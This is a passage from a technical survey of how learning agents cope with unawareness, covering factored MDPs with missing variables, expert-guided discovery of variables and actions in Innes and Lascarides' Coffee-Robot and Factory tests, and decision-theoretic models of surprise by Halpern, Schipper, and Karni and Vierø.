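Computation grows polynomially with the number of variables but exponentially with m, not counting the planner's own computation. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) removes the need for such a planner, but requires the value function to be a weighted sum of suitable terms that each involve only a few variables.

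### When the number of parents is unknown

An agent that does not know the number of parents could treat all n variables as parents, but then the data it needs grow exponentially with n. Chakraborty and Stone's agent looks for the smallest set of parents that adding variables cannot improve. They make two strong assumptions, that every policy eventually visits every state and that planning with a missing parent always noticeably reduces the agent's reward. The simplified Coffee-Robot violates the second assumption, because an agent that doesn't know that rain causes wetness can still deliver coffee perfectly. Chakraborty and Stone expect good results even if this assumption holds only for the most important parents. *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs* (2017) builds on their work for an agent that also has to select the relevant features.

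*Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) proves that, even when the agent makes only one-step decisions, no algorithm can do as well for every possible number of parents as it could if it knew the number in advance.

Rosenberg and Mansour's bound still appears to be the main regret guarantee for an unknown structure in problems with many steps. Some newer work instead relaxes the assumption that the factors describe the world exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Lu and colleagues for a factorisation that is given but only approximately correct. The number of samples needed depends on the size of the parent sets, so leaving out weak parents saves data but also leaves an error that more data cannot remove. For example, suppose X′ is 1 with probability 0.9 when a weak parent is true and 0.8 when it is false, and the parent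 is true half the time. A model without this parent will settle on 0.85 and always be wrong by 0.05.

### When a true parent is not on the list

All these learners take the list of variables as given. Rosenberg and Mansour's algorithm receives it as an input, and *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025), which plans for the worst probabilities that fit the data, also starts from a known set of variables. If a true parent is missing from the list, the learners' guarantees no longer apply.

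Suppose X′ always copies Y, as in the eight trials, but the agent has no variable for Y. It knows only Z, which is unrelated, and sees X′ equal to 1 half the time whatever the value of Z. The probability that Z is a parent of X′ falls to 0.07 after eight such trials, as calculated above, and to about 0.01 after 800 trials in the same proportions. The agent is right about Z, but it is also 99 per cent sure that X′ has no parents, so it treats X′ as random when Y fully determines it. Rosenberg and Mansour's test would not reveal the mistake, because the agent can only check whether adding a variable it already knows changes the prediction.

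If the missing variable tends to keep its value from one step to the next, the agent may infer a cause that does not exist. For example, suppose a warning light always shows whether a machine had a fault one step earlier, and the machine changes between faulty and sound with probability 0.1 at each step. An agent with a variable for the light but none for the fault sees the light stay the same nine times in ten, and infers that the light is its own parent. This model predicts well as long as the agent only watches. If the agent switches the light off while the machine is faulty, the model predicts a 90 per cent chance that it will stay off, but the light will come back on at the next step.

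A missing variable can also make the learned model larger. Suppose ten listed variables each agree with Y 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another. Each improves the prediction of X′ a little, so with enough data the agent will accept all ten as parents. It then needs 1,024 probabilities instead of the two it would need if it knew about Y. If the agent may use only three parents, every set of three will eventually fail the test. The agent could then infer that something is wrong, but not that a variable is missing, because every set would also fail if X′ really had ten parents.

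## How can a factored MDP be learned when variables and actions are missing?

An agent that lacks a variable can sometimes tell from its data that its model is wrong, but the data do not show which variable is missing or how to observe it. Innes and Lascarides therefore add an expert who knows the true model. The expert watches the agent, sometimes tells it that a different action would have been better, and answers its questions. The agent uses these messages and its own trials to build up the full list of variables and actions while learning the parent sets, probabilities and rewards.

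### When the expert speaks

The expert mostly leaves the agent to learn by itself. It offers advice only if three conditions hold:

1. More than μ steps have passed since it last gave advice.
2. The agent is doing badly. Either its recent loss per episode, compared with the best policy, exceeds a tolerance β, or the current episode has lasted more than κ steps.
3. The agent has just made a mistake, meaning that some other action has a higher value Q in the true state.

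In the main tests, μ was 10, β was 0.1 and κ was 50.

The limit κ is needed because an agent that lacks an action may never finish an episode. Coffee-Robot starts out knowing only how to move, so it could go back and forth forever without delivering anything. To estimate the loss in an unfinished episode, the expert assumes that the agent will act perfectly from then on. Suppose the robot starts at the café with the coffee, a state worth 0.63 in the simplified problem. It moves to its owner, does not know how to deliver, and moves back. Even if it now acted perfectly, the episode would be worth only 0.8² × 0.63, or about 0.40, so the estimated loss is already 0.23, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.1. Once enough steps have passed, the expert will speak the next time the robot moves away from its owner still holding the coffee.

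The expert then tells the robot that delivering would have been better than moving. If the robot was unaware of delivering, it adds the action to its list. Innes and Lascarides prove that if the best policy uses an action the agent lacks, either the expert eventually names a new action or the agent's long-run loss settles at β or below. Unlike an agent in an MDPU, which uses the explore action, this agent does not need to search for actions at random.

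### Advice about a state the agent sees only in part

The expert says only that one action would have been better than another in the last step, without describing the state. Innes and Lascarides considered two fuller kinds of advice and rejected both. The expert could give the value of every variable, but this might introduce many terms the agent doesn't know. It could instead mention only the variables it knows the agent is aware of, but then the advice might be false. For a robot that is unaware of rain, the advice would be "when you are at home without coffee, get the umbrella before you move", which is wrong on dry days.

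Advice about "the last step" avoids both problems, but the expert means the true state, including the rain, while the agent takes the advice to mean any state that looks the same to it.

The agent permanently records two facts from what it hears. Getting the umbrella is a possible action, and it is better than moving in at least one state that looks like the current one. Both facts remain true whatever the agent discovers later. The agent also adopts a provisional rule that getting the umbrella is better in every state that looks like the current one. It can follow this rule even if its own data favour another action.

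### How a misunderstanding reveals a variable

The agent discovers that a variable is missing when a provisional rule turns out to be wrong. Suppose Coffee-Robot gets a reward for delivering coffee and a smaller one for staying dry. It has variables for coffee, location, wetness and the umbrella, but none for rain. On Monday it sets off without the umbrella, and the expert says that getting the umbrella would have been better. The robot then follows the rule of always getting the umbrella first. On Thursday this wastes a step because the weather is dry, and the expert says that moving would have been better.

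| | True state | What the robot sees | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | At home, dry, no coffee, no umbrella, raining | At home, dry, no coffee, no umbrella | Get umbrella |
| Thursday | At home, dry, no coffee, no umbrella, not raining | At home, dry, no coffee, no umbrella | Move |

The robot's two provisional rules now contradict each other. Since the expert never makes mistakes, the true states must have differed in a way the robot cannot see. The robot asks which variable differed between the two occasions, and the expert answers rain. The robot adds a variable for rain and drops both provisional rules, but keeps the permanent statements.

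The expert has to name only one variable that differed between Monday and Thursday, and it need not be the one that explains the conflict. If the days also differed in some other way unknown to the robot, the expert might name that variable instead of rain. The robot may therefore need several conflicts before it learns about rain.

This exchange also solves the coin-toss problem, in which an agent without the variable Z could not average more than 0.5 however much data it had. Suppose the agent takes action a when Z is false, and the expert says b would have been better. The agent then prefers b in every round, until the expert sees it take b when Z is true and says a would have been better. The agent asks what differed, learns about Z and can raise its average to 1. This works only if the agent can observe Z from then on. Innes and Lascarides assume that it can. Under this assumption, a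 doctor who hears of a gene for the first time can immediately test for it.

### Rewards that do not fit

An agent can also discover a gap from its rewards, without advice, because the method assumes that the state fully determines the reward.

Coffee-Robot begins by assuming that its reward depends only on whether its owner has coffee. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.1 at one step and 0 at another, and the owner has no coffee either time. No function of that one variable can produce both rewards. The robot therefore asks the expert which other variable affects the reward, and the expert answers that it depends on whether the robot is wet. The robot adds this variable and can then assign 0.1 to being dry and 0 to being wet.

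The expert's answer may again be incomplete, since if several unknown variables affect the reward, the expert can name one and wait for the agent to ask again. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent eventually learns the correct reward for every state it can reach with the actions it knows.

This part of the method would fail if rewards were noisy. A robot with a slightly noisy reward sensor would receive different rewards in the same true state, and would keep asking for variables that do not exist.

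### Keeping what the agent has learned

A new action is easy to add to the model. The agent has never performed the action, so it has no old data to reinterpret, and it gives the action a new network with the default prior. A new variable Z is harder to add because any known variable might depend on Z, and the agent has no record of Z's values in past trials.

The agent could estimate these missing values, but this requires repeated passes through its whole history and makes it hard to keep the decision trees small. It could instead use only the trials since the discovery to score parent sets that include Z, and the full record to score all other sets. Innes and Lascarides reject this because it favours the sets scored on less data. In the eight-trial example from the previous section, the probability of the eight outcomes with Y as the parent of X′ was 1/25, and it falls to 1/30 if a ninth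 trial fits the pattern. If Z were scored on the ninth trial alone, the probability of its data would be 1/2, so Z would appear 15 times as good as Y although it had done no better than chance.

Their solution is to discard the old trials but keep the conclusions drawn from them. The old posterior probabilities of the parent sets become the basis of a new prior:

P_new(set without Z) = (1 − ρ) × P_old(set)

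P_new(set with Z) = ρ × P_old(same set without Z)

Innes and Lascarides illustrate this with the farmer's problem. When the farmer discovers fungus, each candidate set of causes for the yield, such as fertiliser alone, gains a counterpart that also includes fungus. In the eight-trial example, Y had a posterior probability of 0.74 and the empty set had 0.26. With ρ = 0.1, the discovery of Z changes these as follows:

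| Parent set of X′ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.234 |
| Y | 0.74 | 0.666 |
| Z | – | 0.026 |
| Y and Z | – | 0.074 |

Having Y as the only parent is still about 2.8 times as likely as having no parent, as reverse Bayesianism requires. The total probability that Y is a parent, with or without Z, also stays at 0.74. The probability that Z is a parent is 0.1, the same as the original prior gave every variable.

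Keeping the old ratio is sensible if Y influences X′, but less so if Y was only a substitute for Z. Suppose the robot learned to predict getting wet from whether the café was crowded, because people shelter there when it rains. Discovering rain should make the robot doubt that crowds affect whether it gets wet. This is the kind of case Steele and Stefánsson had in mind when they argued that a discovery can be evidence about old possibilities. The update leaves the probability that the crowd variable is a parent unchanged, so the robot has to correct it through new trials, which can be slow. In the previous section's example of an irrelevant variable, 800 trials reduced its odds of being a parent only about elevenfold.

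The agent carries over its beliefs about parent sets without weakening them, but it gives its old probability estimates a fixed weight. It sets the real counts to zero and replaces them with pseudo-counts in the proportions that the old model predicts. If the old model gave X′ a five-in-six chance of being 1 when Y is 1, the new pseudo-counts favour 1 by five to one when Y is 1, whatever the value of Z. A constant K sets their total weight, and Innes and Lascarides used K = 5. Because this weight is the same whether the old estimate came from eight trials or eight thousand, a handful of new observations can outweigh it.

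The agent keeps the same value function after a discovery. Until it learns otherwise, it assumes that the value of a state does not depend on the new variable.

### What the theorem guarantees

Innes and Lascarides prove that an agent that follows this method ends up with an average loss per episode within the expert's tolerance β, whichever variables and actions it knew at the start. The theorem has several conditions:

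- The expert knows the true model, is cooperative and never makes a mistake.
- The agent's initial lists of variables and actions may be incomplete, but everything on them belongs to the true model.
- The best policy always brings an episode to an end.
- Every variable matters to the best policy. For each variable, there are two states that differ only in that variable and in which the best policy takes different actions.

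The last condition ensures that a missing variable can cause a conflict between two pieces of advice. If a variable never changes which action is best, it will never make the expert's advice conflict, so the agent may never learn of it. This need not reduce the agent's reward.

The guarantee covers only the long run and does not bound the number of steps or messages the agent needs, whereas the results for URMAX specify when learning takes polynomial time. The tolerance can also be large relative to the value of a state. For a robot in a state worth 0.63, a loss of 0.1 is about a sixth of that value.

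The theorem also leaves out the reward lost to exploration. The agent in the tests takes a random action one time in ten, so it loses some reward however much it knows. In the coin-toss problem, a fully informed agent that does this picks the wrong action in 5 per cent of rounds and averages a reward of 0.95 instead of 1. Its measured loss would never fall within a tolerance of 0.01. The theorem could hold at such a low tolerance only if the agent explored less and less over time, or if the comparison excluded the reward lost to exploration.

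### Tests on Coffee-Robot and Factory

Innes and Lascarides tested the method on Coffee-Robot, which they ran 50 times for 1,000 steps each, and on a larger problem called Factory.

In Factory, an agent shapes, paints and connects two parts, and earns more if the product's quality matches the customer's order. Bolting the parts together gives high quality and gluing them gives low quality. The agent starts with four of the 14 actions and one of the 14 variables, which records whether the parts are connected, so it treats connecting them as the only goal. Innes and Lascarides ran this problem 20 times for 10,000 steps each.

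They compared the standard agent with several others:

| Agent | How it differs |
|---|---|
| Non-conservative | Resets its transition model and value function after every discovery |
| True policy | Knows the best policy from the start, but still explores |
| Random | Chooses every action at random |
| Low tolerance | Has an expert with β = 0.01 |
| High tolerance | Has an expert with β = 0.5 |

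The standard agent converged on the best policy for both problems. The non-conservative agent also learned the best policy for Coffee-Robot, but it took longer, and it was slower on Factory too. Keeping old conclusions therefore speeds up learning, even though some of them may come from a misleading model.

Factory has 774,144 state-action pairs, so in 10,000 steps the agent could have tried at most 1.3 per cent of them. An agent that had to try every action in every state, as URMAX does, could not have learned the problem in that time. Innes and Lascarides say the true state space has around a million states, but they seem to have confused states with state-action pairs. Dividing 774,144 by 14 actions gives 55,296 states, still far more than the roughly 1,000 they cite for the walking robot.

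With the high-tolerance expert, the robot in Coffee-Robot typically never learned that it could get the umbrella. It delivered coffee well enough to stay within the tolerance, and the umbrella would have added only a little reward, so the expert did not mention it. The robot's final policy was only marginally worse, but the robot could not tell that it lacked an action, because the expert's silence meant only that the loss was acceptable. On Factory, where there is more to discover, the tolerance had a larger effect on how quickly the agent discovered variables and actions and improved its policy.

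The tests do not show how much of the agent's performance comes from its own learning and how much from the expert, because they include no agent that follows the expert's advice without building a model. The tests also put no penalty on the expert's messages, and Innes and Lascarides leave a limited communication budget to future work.

### Decisions with a single step

The method grew out of earlier work on simpler problems, in which the agent observes a situation, acts once and receives a reward. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learns a decision network, a graph that links its actions and observations to their outcomes and the reward. In the main example, the barley farmer, the expert might say that applying pesticide and no fertiliser would have been better, which introduces pesticide as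 a new action. If the agent asks what it cares about besides yield and protein, the expert might answer "bad publicity".

This agent can also ask the expert what a variable affects. It does so when it knows of a variable, such as temperature, but finds no plausible effect for it in the data. The expert might answer that temperature affects the risk of weeds, which would reveal another variable.

Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems with 21 binary variables each. The agent started with two of the variables and received 3,000 pieces of evidence, either trials or messages. Each message took the place of a trial, so in these tests advice had a price. The table gives the average loss per decision after learning, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 50, for the problems on which the agent did best and worst:

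| Agent | Best problem | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Discards its conclusions after a discovery | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Never revises its first model's structure | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The standard agent learned a much better policy than one that kept its original list of variables, but the difference in total reward during training was small. Discovering variables helps mainly after the agent has learned to use them. On the best problem, the standard agent collected a total reward of 70,043 and the agent that never revised its structure collected 69,541, a gap of less than 1 per cent.

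More advice did not always help. An expert with a very low tolerance sent up to 15 times as many messages. The agent's policy improved faster at first, but on the best problem its final loss was 0.51 instead of 0.34, and it earned about 30 per cent less in total because it had fewer trials.

The agent that started with all 21 variables often took three to eight times as long to run, because it had to consider a great many parent sets before it had the data to rule them out. An agent that discovers variables one at a time can use what it has already learned to narrow the search.

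On the barley problem, the agent learned a near-optimal policy even when it did not discover every variable. In one run it never became aware of weeds or infestation, so it linked the prevalence of insects directly to the yield. This makes the model a less accurate explanation of what happens in the field, but the farmer's decisions can be just as good.

In their other 2019 paper, *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides extended the tests to problems with 12, 24 and 36 variables. The agent started with one action and one outcome variable, and converged on the best policy for each problem within 5,000 trials. As with Coffee-Robot, a tolerant expert did not mention the last few actions.

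This paper also has a convergence theorem, but it applies only if the agent never rules out an unlikely parent set. The tested agent did rule out such sets, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. An agent without this shortcut may be impossible to run. When Innes and colleagues removed this and other simplifications in 2018, between 70 and 100 per cent of runs ran out of time or memory, depending on the problem. As a partial safeguard, the 2019 agent gives 1 per cent of the weight to its original prior whenever it discovers a variable, so it can reconsider sets it had ruled out.

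### Why doesn't the expert supply the policy?

The expert in the theorem can work out the value of every action in every state, so it could give the agent the best policy at the start, and the agent would not need to discover anything.

Innes and colleagues answer that many human experts cannot set out everything they know and can only say what is relevant when a particular case comes up. For example, a pharmacologist may see that a drug is wrong for a patient with a certain gene but be unable to list in advance every factor that could make a drug unsuitable. Explaining everything would also take the expert a lot of time. Innes and Lascarides compare the arrangement to an apprenticeship, in which the teacher mostly lets the learner practise and occasionally steps in.

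The 2018 paper adds a computational reason for giving advice piece by piece. The number of possible causal structures grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, so an agent that hears of ten new variables at once has an enormous number of ways to connect them. The expert in that paper may therefore use at most one new term per message. This is a good reason to introduce variables gradually, but it isn't a good reason to withhold the policy, because an agent with the whole policy could act well without knowing the causal structure.

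The agent might still need the structure for other purposes. Innes and Lascarides want it to be able to justify its decisions, and a policy specifies actions but not the reasons for them. A model is also useful if the goal changes. If Coffee-Robot's owner stopped caring whether the robot got wet, the robot could use a model to work out a new policy itself instead of having to ask for one.

The argument from human limits is convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with the theorem, which requires an expert who can estimate the agent's loss and compare the exact values of actions in the true state. Someone who cannot list the relevant variables cannot do this reliably. In all these tests the expert was a program with access to the true model, so they do not show how well the method works with the human experts whose limits justify it.

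### Experts who make mistakes

Both 2019 papers leave fallible experts to future work. The problem is serious for this method because the agent treats a contradiction as proof that a variable is missing. An expert who is wrong 1 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 50 pieces of advice. If mistaken advice conflicts with earlier correct advice, the agent asks the expert which variable differed between the two states. The question has no true answer if the states were identical. If they differed in something unimportant, the expert may name that, and the agent adds a variable it does not need. The method has no step for removing a variable, so the mistake permanently enlarges the model.

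An agent could instead treat a conflict as evidence that a variable is missing. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a variable is missing in some visible state. Two pieces of advice about that state conflict half the time if a variable is missing, but only about 2 per cent of the time, because of expert mistakes, if none is. By Bayes' rule, one conflict raises the probability of a missing variable to about 74 per cent, and another independent conflict raises it to about 99 per cent. The agent could wait for the second conflict before adding a variable. However, it would need an estimate of how often the expert is wrong and an initial probability that its model is incomplete.

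The same caution would be necessary if a large language model took the expert's place. A language model could suggest rain to explain why a robot sometimes needs an umbrella. But unless it had access to the true state on Monday and Thursday, its suggestion would be a guess from general knowledge, while the theorem's expert reports a real difference. The agent could test the suggestion by observing the weather and scoring rain as a possible parent, as it does for any other variable. It would then need a way to drop suggestions that proved useless.

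### Learning to recognise a new concept

Innes and Lascarides also assume that the expert and the agent share a formal language, and that the agent can observe a variable as soon as it hears the name. In *SECURE* (2024), Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, including Lascarides, drop the second assumption and replace the formal language with short sentences and pointing gestures. For example, a user tells a robot arm to put the two granny smith apples in a basket, but the robot has never encountered the term "granny smith". An existing object detector that finds things from a written description could locate fruit in general but did not work for this variety.

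The robot can tell from the unknown word that it lacks a concept, so it does not have to wait for contradictory advice. It adds the term to its vocabulary and, if it has no other information, gives each object on the table a 0.5 probability of being a granny smith. It can then ask the user to show it one, or act on its current guess and risk a serious failure.

The robot also uses what the user's words imply. Suppose there are six apples on the table. Without further information, any combination of them could be granny smiths, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. "The two granny smith apples" implies that there are exactly two, which leaves 15. If the robot asks to see a granny smith and the user points to one, five possibilities remain for the other. If it asks to see both, only one possibility remains, but the user has to point twice. The robot compares questions by how much uncertainty it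 expects each to remove and how much effort each requires from the user, which depends on the number of objects the user must point to and the number of descriptive terms in the question.

The robot can also learn from what a correction implies. If it picks up the wrong apple, the user might say, "No. This is a golden delicious." The robot does not assume that different concepts exclude each other, so the label alone would not rule out that the apple is also a granny smith. But because the user objected to its choice, the robot can infer that the apple is not a granny smith. If the robot says it has finished and the user points to another granny smith, the robot learns that it left one out of the basket.

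To recognise granny smiths in later tasks, the robot averages the visual features of the objects it believes are granny smiths, does the same for those it believes are not, and compares each new object with the two averages. Rubavicius and colleagues tested the system in a simulated world of blocks and with real apples. The system needed less data than agents that did not talk to the user or did not work out what the user's words implied. Rubavicius and colleagues also report that agents that drew these inferences could revise false initial beliefs over a longer interaction.

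This fills a gap in the earlier method, but it addresses a narrower kind of unawareness. The robot has to find out which objects a word refers to, whereas Coffee-Robot has to find out that rain exists and how rain changes the effects of its actions. The system also still takes whatever the user says as true, and its inferences can turn one mistake into several. If the user is asked for both granny smiths and points to one correct apple and one wrong one, the robot will believe that the wrong apple is a granny smith and that the one the user overlooked is not.

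## How should an agent allow for surprises it cannot describe?

An agent with no expert to correct it has to find its mistakes from the results of its own actions. If a false belief leads it to actions whose results fit the belief, it may never discover the mistake. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models such agents, and then models an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete. To act on this suspicion, the agent needs to estimate how likely each action is to surprise it and what a surprise would be worth.

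### Why an agent may never find out that it is wrong

In their framework, a causal model is a set of variables with equations that calculate the value of each variable from the others and from chance factors. An action sets some variables to chosen values and lets the agent observe others. The agent does not know which causal model is true, so it gives each candidate a probability and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

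Bayes' rule fails when the agent observes something that every model it believes in rules out. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø therefore add backup beliefs, using a conditional probability system. This system specifies which probabilities the agent will adopt for each set of models that the evidence might leave. The backup beliefs don't affect the agent's choices until such a surprise happens.

Their first example is a story about British rule in India. A governor offered a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Many of the snakes escaped, and there were soon more than before. In the formal version, the snake population is 0, 1 or 2, each unit of snakes costs the governor 2, and paying the bounty costs 1. The governor is certain of a model in which nobody breeds snakes:

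| | Snakes he expects | Actual snakes | Payoff he expects | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 0 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| No bounty | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

He offers the bounty because he prefers −1 to −2. His model cannot explain the result, so he turns to his backup beliefs, which give the true model a probability of one. He then withdraws the bounty.

In the other example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun will not rise otherwise. Under this belief, a day with the ritual is worth 9 and a day without it is worth 0. The sun rises after every ritual, so the tribe keeps its belief. Only skipping the ritual would produce evidence against the belief, and the belief gives the tribe a strong reason not to skip it.

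Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state. The agent's action is the best one given its beliefs, and no possible result of the action would change those beliefs. A steady state based on a false belief can be harmless. If the bounty had cost 3 instead of 1, the governor would have expected −3 from it, so he would never have offered it or learned about breeding. He would have lost nothing, since offering no bounty is the best choice anyway.

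If outcomes don't depend on chance and the true model is among the candidates, including those in the backup beliefs, the agent always reaches a steady state, because each change of belief eliminates at least one of finitely many models. If outcomes do depend on chance, the agent may never settle. Suppose it believes that one of two levers pays out 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both pay out 50 per cent. While the agent pulls the left lever, each win multiplies the odds that the left one is better by 1.5, and each loss halves them, so a win and a loss together cut the odds by a quarter. Eventually the agent switches to the right lever, where the same thing happens, so it keeps switching for ever.

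Each result is possible under both of the agent's models, so the agent never turns to its backup beliefs. Its long-run record would show that both models are wrong, because neither predicts that both levers pay out half the time. But Bayes' rule only compares the models with each other and does not test whether either fits the record well.

The governor recovers quickly because his backup beliefs already include snake breeding. Halpern and colleagues treat these beliefs as an analyst's description of how he will react, not as something he has in mind. The designer of an artificial agent would have to include the missing variable in advance, or the agent would have to learn of it from someone like Innes and Lascarides' expert.

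### A value for learning something unforeseeable

Halpern and colleagues then consider an agent that knows its list of models may be incomplete. It values an action a as follows:

VAL*(a) = ξ(a) v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × E[u + δ max VAL*(a′)]

ξ(a) is the agent's probability that the action will lead to something its current beliefs cannot explain. v* is the value it places on learning something unforeseeable, including the effect on later rewards. The rest is the usual sum of the immediate reward u and the value of the best next action a′, discounted by δ and averaged over the models it believes in. After each step, it updates both its beliefs about the models and its estimates of ξ.

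Suppose the tribe uses this rule with δ = 0.9 and expects no surprise from the ritual. Performing the ritual every day is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. If the tribe skips it once and the sun stays down, as the tribe expects, it gets 0 that day and can resume the next, which is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. (A footnote in the paper gives 0 for skipping, which overlooks that the tribe can resume.) Skipping is therefore worthwhile only if

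ξ × (v* − 81) > 9

If a sunrise is worth 10 and performing the ritual lowers the day's payoff by 1, the tribe would in fact get 10 every day without the ritual, or 100 in total after discounting. Even if it guessed this value of v* correctly, it would skip the ritual only if it thought a surprise at least 47 per cent likely. With δ = 0.99, the figure drops to about 8 per cent, because the future benefits of the discovery count for more. An agent can therefore know that its beliefs may be incomplete and still remain in a steady state based on a false belief.

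If v* is low, the same formula makes the agent avoid actions that might surprise it. The rule uses a single v* for all actions, so it cannot represent an agent that expects pleasant surprises from one action and nasty ones from another. It also doesn't specify how to choose ξ and v*.

### How likely is a surprise?

A biologist can estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species, even though she cannot give a probability to finding a particular species she has never conceived of. In *Predicting the Unpredictable Under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022) uses this idea to connect unawareness with the statistics of species sampling. His agent identifies each kind of item only by when that kind first appeared, so before seeing any items it can bet that the second will be of the same kind as the first.

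Schipper assumes that each item is drawn in the same way, so the order of the repeats should not matter. For example, "the first two items match and the third differs" should be as likely as "the last two match and the first differs". He also assumes that the chance of seeing a known kind again depends only on how often it has appeared and on the number n of items so far. If the chance of a new kind depends only on n, the agent must follow a rule named after the geneticist Warren Ewens:

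chance that the next item is new = θ / (θ + n)

The number θ measures how much novelty the agent expects. After nine observations with θ = 1, the chance that the next is something new is 1/10. This special case goes back to Augustus De Morgan in 1838.

We can infer the agent's θ from its bets. If the agent is risk-neutral and would pay at most z for a bet that pays 1 when the second item is of a new kind, then θ = z/(1 − z). A price of 0.5 gives θ = 1. A price of 0.8 gives θ = 4, which makes the chance of something new after nine observations 4/13, or about 0.31.

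Under Ewens's rule, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind does not depend on how many kinds the agent has seen. A more general rule, which Schipper takes from Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell, sets this chance to (αk + θ)/(n + θ), where k is the number of kinds seen and α is at least 0 and below 1. Both rules leave the probability ratios among known kinds unchanged after a discovery, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

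The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, does not require the agent to choose θ or α. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by n. This is the fraction of the n items that would be new to an agent that had seen only the others, since an item would be new only if its kind appears once.

Suppose Coffee-Robot has tried a shortcut to the café nine times and recorded the conditions on each trip. The table gives the chance that the tenth trip brings something new, for three possible records:

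| Times each kind appeared | Ewens, θ = 1 | Pitman and Zabell, θ = 1, α = 0.5 | Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The sample is too small to justify the Good-Turing estimate of zero in the first row. A condition that occurs on 28 per cent of trips has about a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in nine. In the last row, the estimate from Ewens's rule with θ = 1 looks too low. With that value, the rule predicts an average of 2.8 kinds in nine trips, but the robot met five, closer to the 5.1 predicted with θ = 4.

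All these estimates assume that the next observation is like the earlier ones. Nine trips in summer are a poor guide to a trip in winter, and experience with one action may not apply to another. After a thousand mornings with the ritual, the tribe has seen only one kind of morning, so the Good-Turing estimate of the probability of something new is zero. That estimate is accurate for the next morning with the ritual but irrelevant to a morning without it. The tribe has never skipped the ritual, so n is zero for that action and Ewens's rule gives novelty a probability of one, but only because the first item in any sample is new to that sample.

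Something can also be new to the sample without being unforeseen. The robot may have a variable for snow but not have met any on the shortcut. These rules then overestimate the chance of a surprise outside its model. The rules can also miss a gap in the model completely. In the coin-toss problem, the agent that lacks the variable Z soon sees both possible rewards, 0 and 1, and then nothing new, so its estimated chance of novelty falls towards zero while it continues to lose half the reward it could earn. The estimates are most useful when a gap in the model produces a new kind of observation.

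Schipper concedes that in his model a discovery never overturns the agent's other beliefs. The agent predicts only whether something new will appear, not what it will be or how much it will matter.

### What is a surprise worth?

Suppose the robot has taken its usual route a thousand times, with an average reward of 0.6 and so few surprises that it can ignore them. The shortcut is worth 0.7 if the trip brings nothing new, and the robot estimates a 0.1 chance of something new, as in the middle row of the table. The earlier example of a catch-all state used the same numbers, and the less familiar action was better only if the unknown was worth more than −0.3.

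In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014; journal version 2017), Karni and Vierø derive such a value from the agent's choices. They add a consequence, x, to the known ones to mean "none of the above". In their example, a patient chooses between an old medicine and a new one. Each can succeed, fail or have an effect that nobody has thought of, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, of which the patient can fully describe four.

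Economists usually measure how much someone values a consequence by offering bets on it, but nobody can promise to deliver an unknown consequence if none has turned up. Karni and Vierø therefore allow bets that pay x only in states where at least one action leads to something new. The bet then delivers whatever that turns out to be. They show that if the agent's preferences among the permitted bets meet conditions like those of ordinary expected utility theory, the agent behaves as if it had a utility u*(x) for the unknown. The value of an action is then

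Σ P(c | a) u(c) + P(x | a) u*(x)

where the sum runs over the known consequences c.

A high u*(x) represents excitement about the unknown, and a low one represents fear. If the robot's u*(x) is 0, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the robot takes it. If u*(x) is −1, the shortcut is worth 0.53, and the robot takes its usual route.

Both robots are rational under the theory, so it doesn't help a designer decide which value to program. In one version of Karni and Vierø's example, the patient prefers the new medicine partly because she values an unknown effect more highly than a cure. The theory allows this, though few doctors would view side effects that way.

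Halpern and colleagues' v* can lead to a different choice because it includes the benefit of learning. Suppose the robot expects to lose 1 today if it meets a surprise on the shortcut, but to learn something worth 0.05 on each of the next 40 trips. Then v* is −1 + 40 × 0.05 = 1, without discounting and relative to the later rewards the robot expects anyway. The shortcut is then worth 0.73, so the robot takes it. If u*(x) covers only today's loss of 1, the robot stays on its usual route. The two theories conflict only if we apply the one-off value to a repeated choice. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends Karni and Vierø's work to decisions over time.

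Karni and Vierø also let a discovery lead the agent to expect more surprises or fewer. Exploring the Earth left fewer regions to discover, whereas discovering the structure of DNA raised new questions. Ewens's rule cannot represent the DNA case, because its chance of novelty falls with every observation. Under Pitman and Zabell's rule, a discovery can raise that chance. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, a robot that had met two kinds of conditions in nine trips would raise its estimated chance of meeting a new kind on the next trip from 0.20 to 0.23 if the tenth trip brought a third.

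Karni and Vierø's agent anticipates new consequences but not new actions, which they leave to later work. The robot can therefore use the theory to compare two routes, but not to decide whether to look for a third.

### Past surprises as a reason for caution

An agent may have good reason to expect surprises without being able to estimate their probability or value. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, argue that someone who has often discovered possibilities she had missed can infer by induction that she is probably missing others now. Under the standard logic of belief and awareness, by contrast, she cannot believe that there are propositions she is unaware of.

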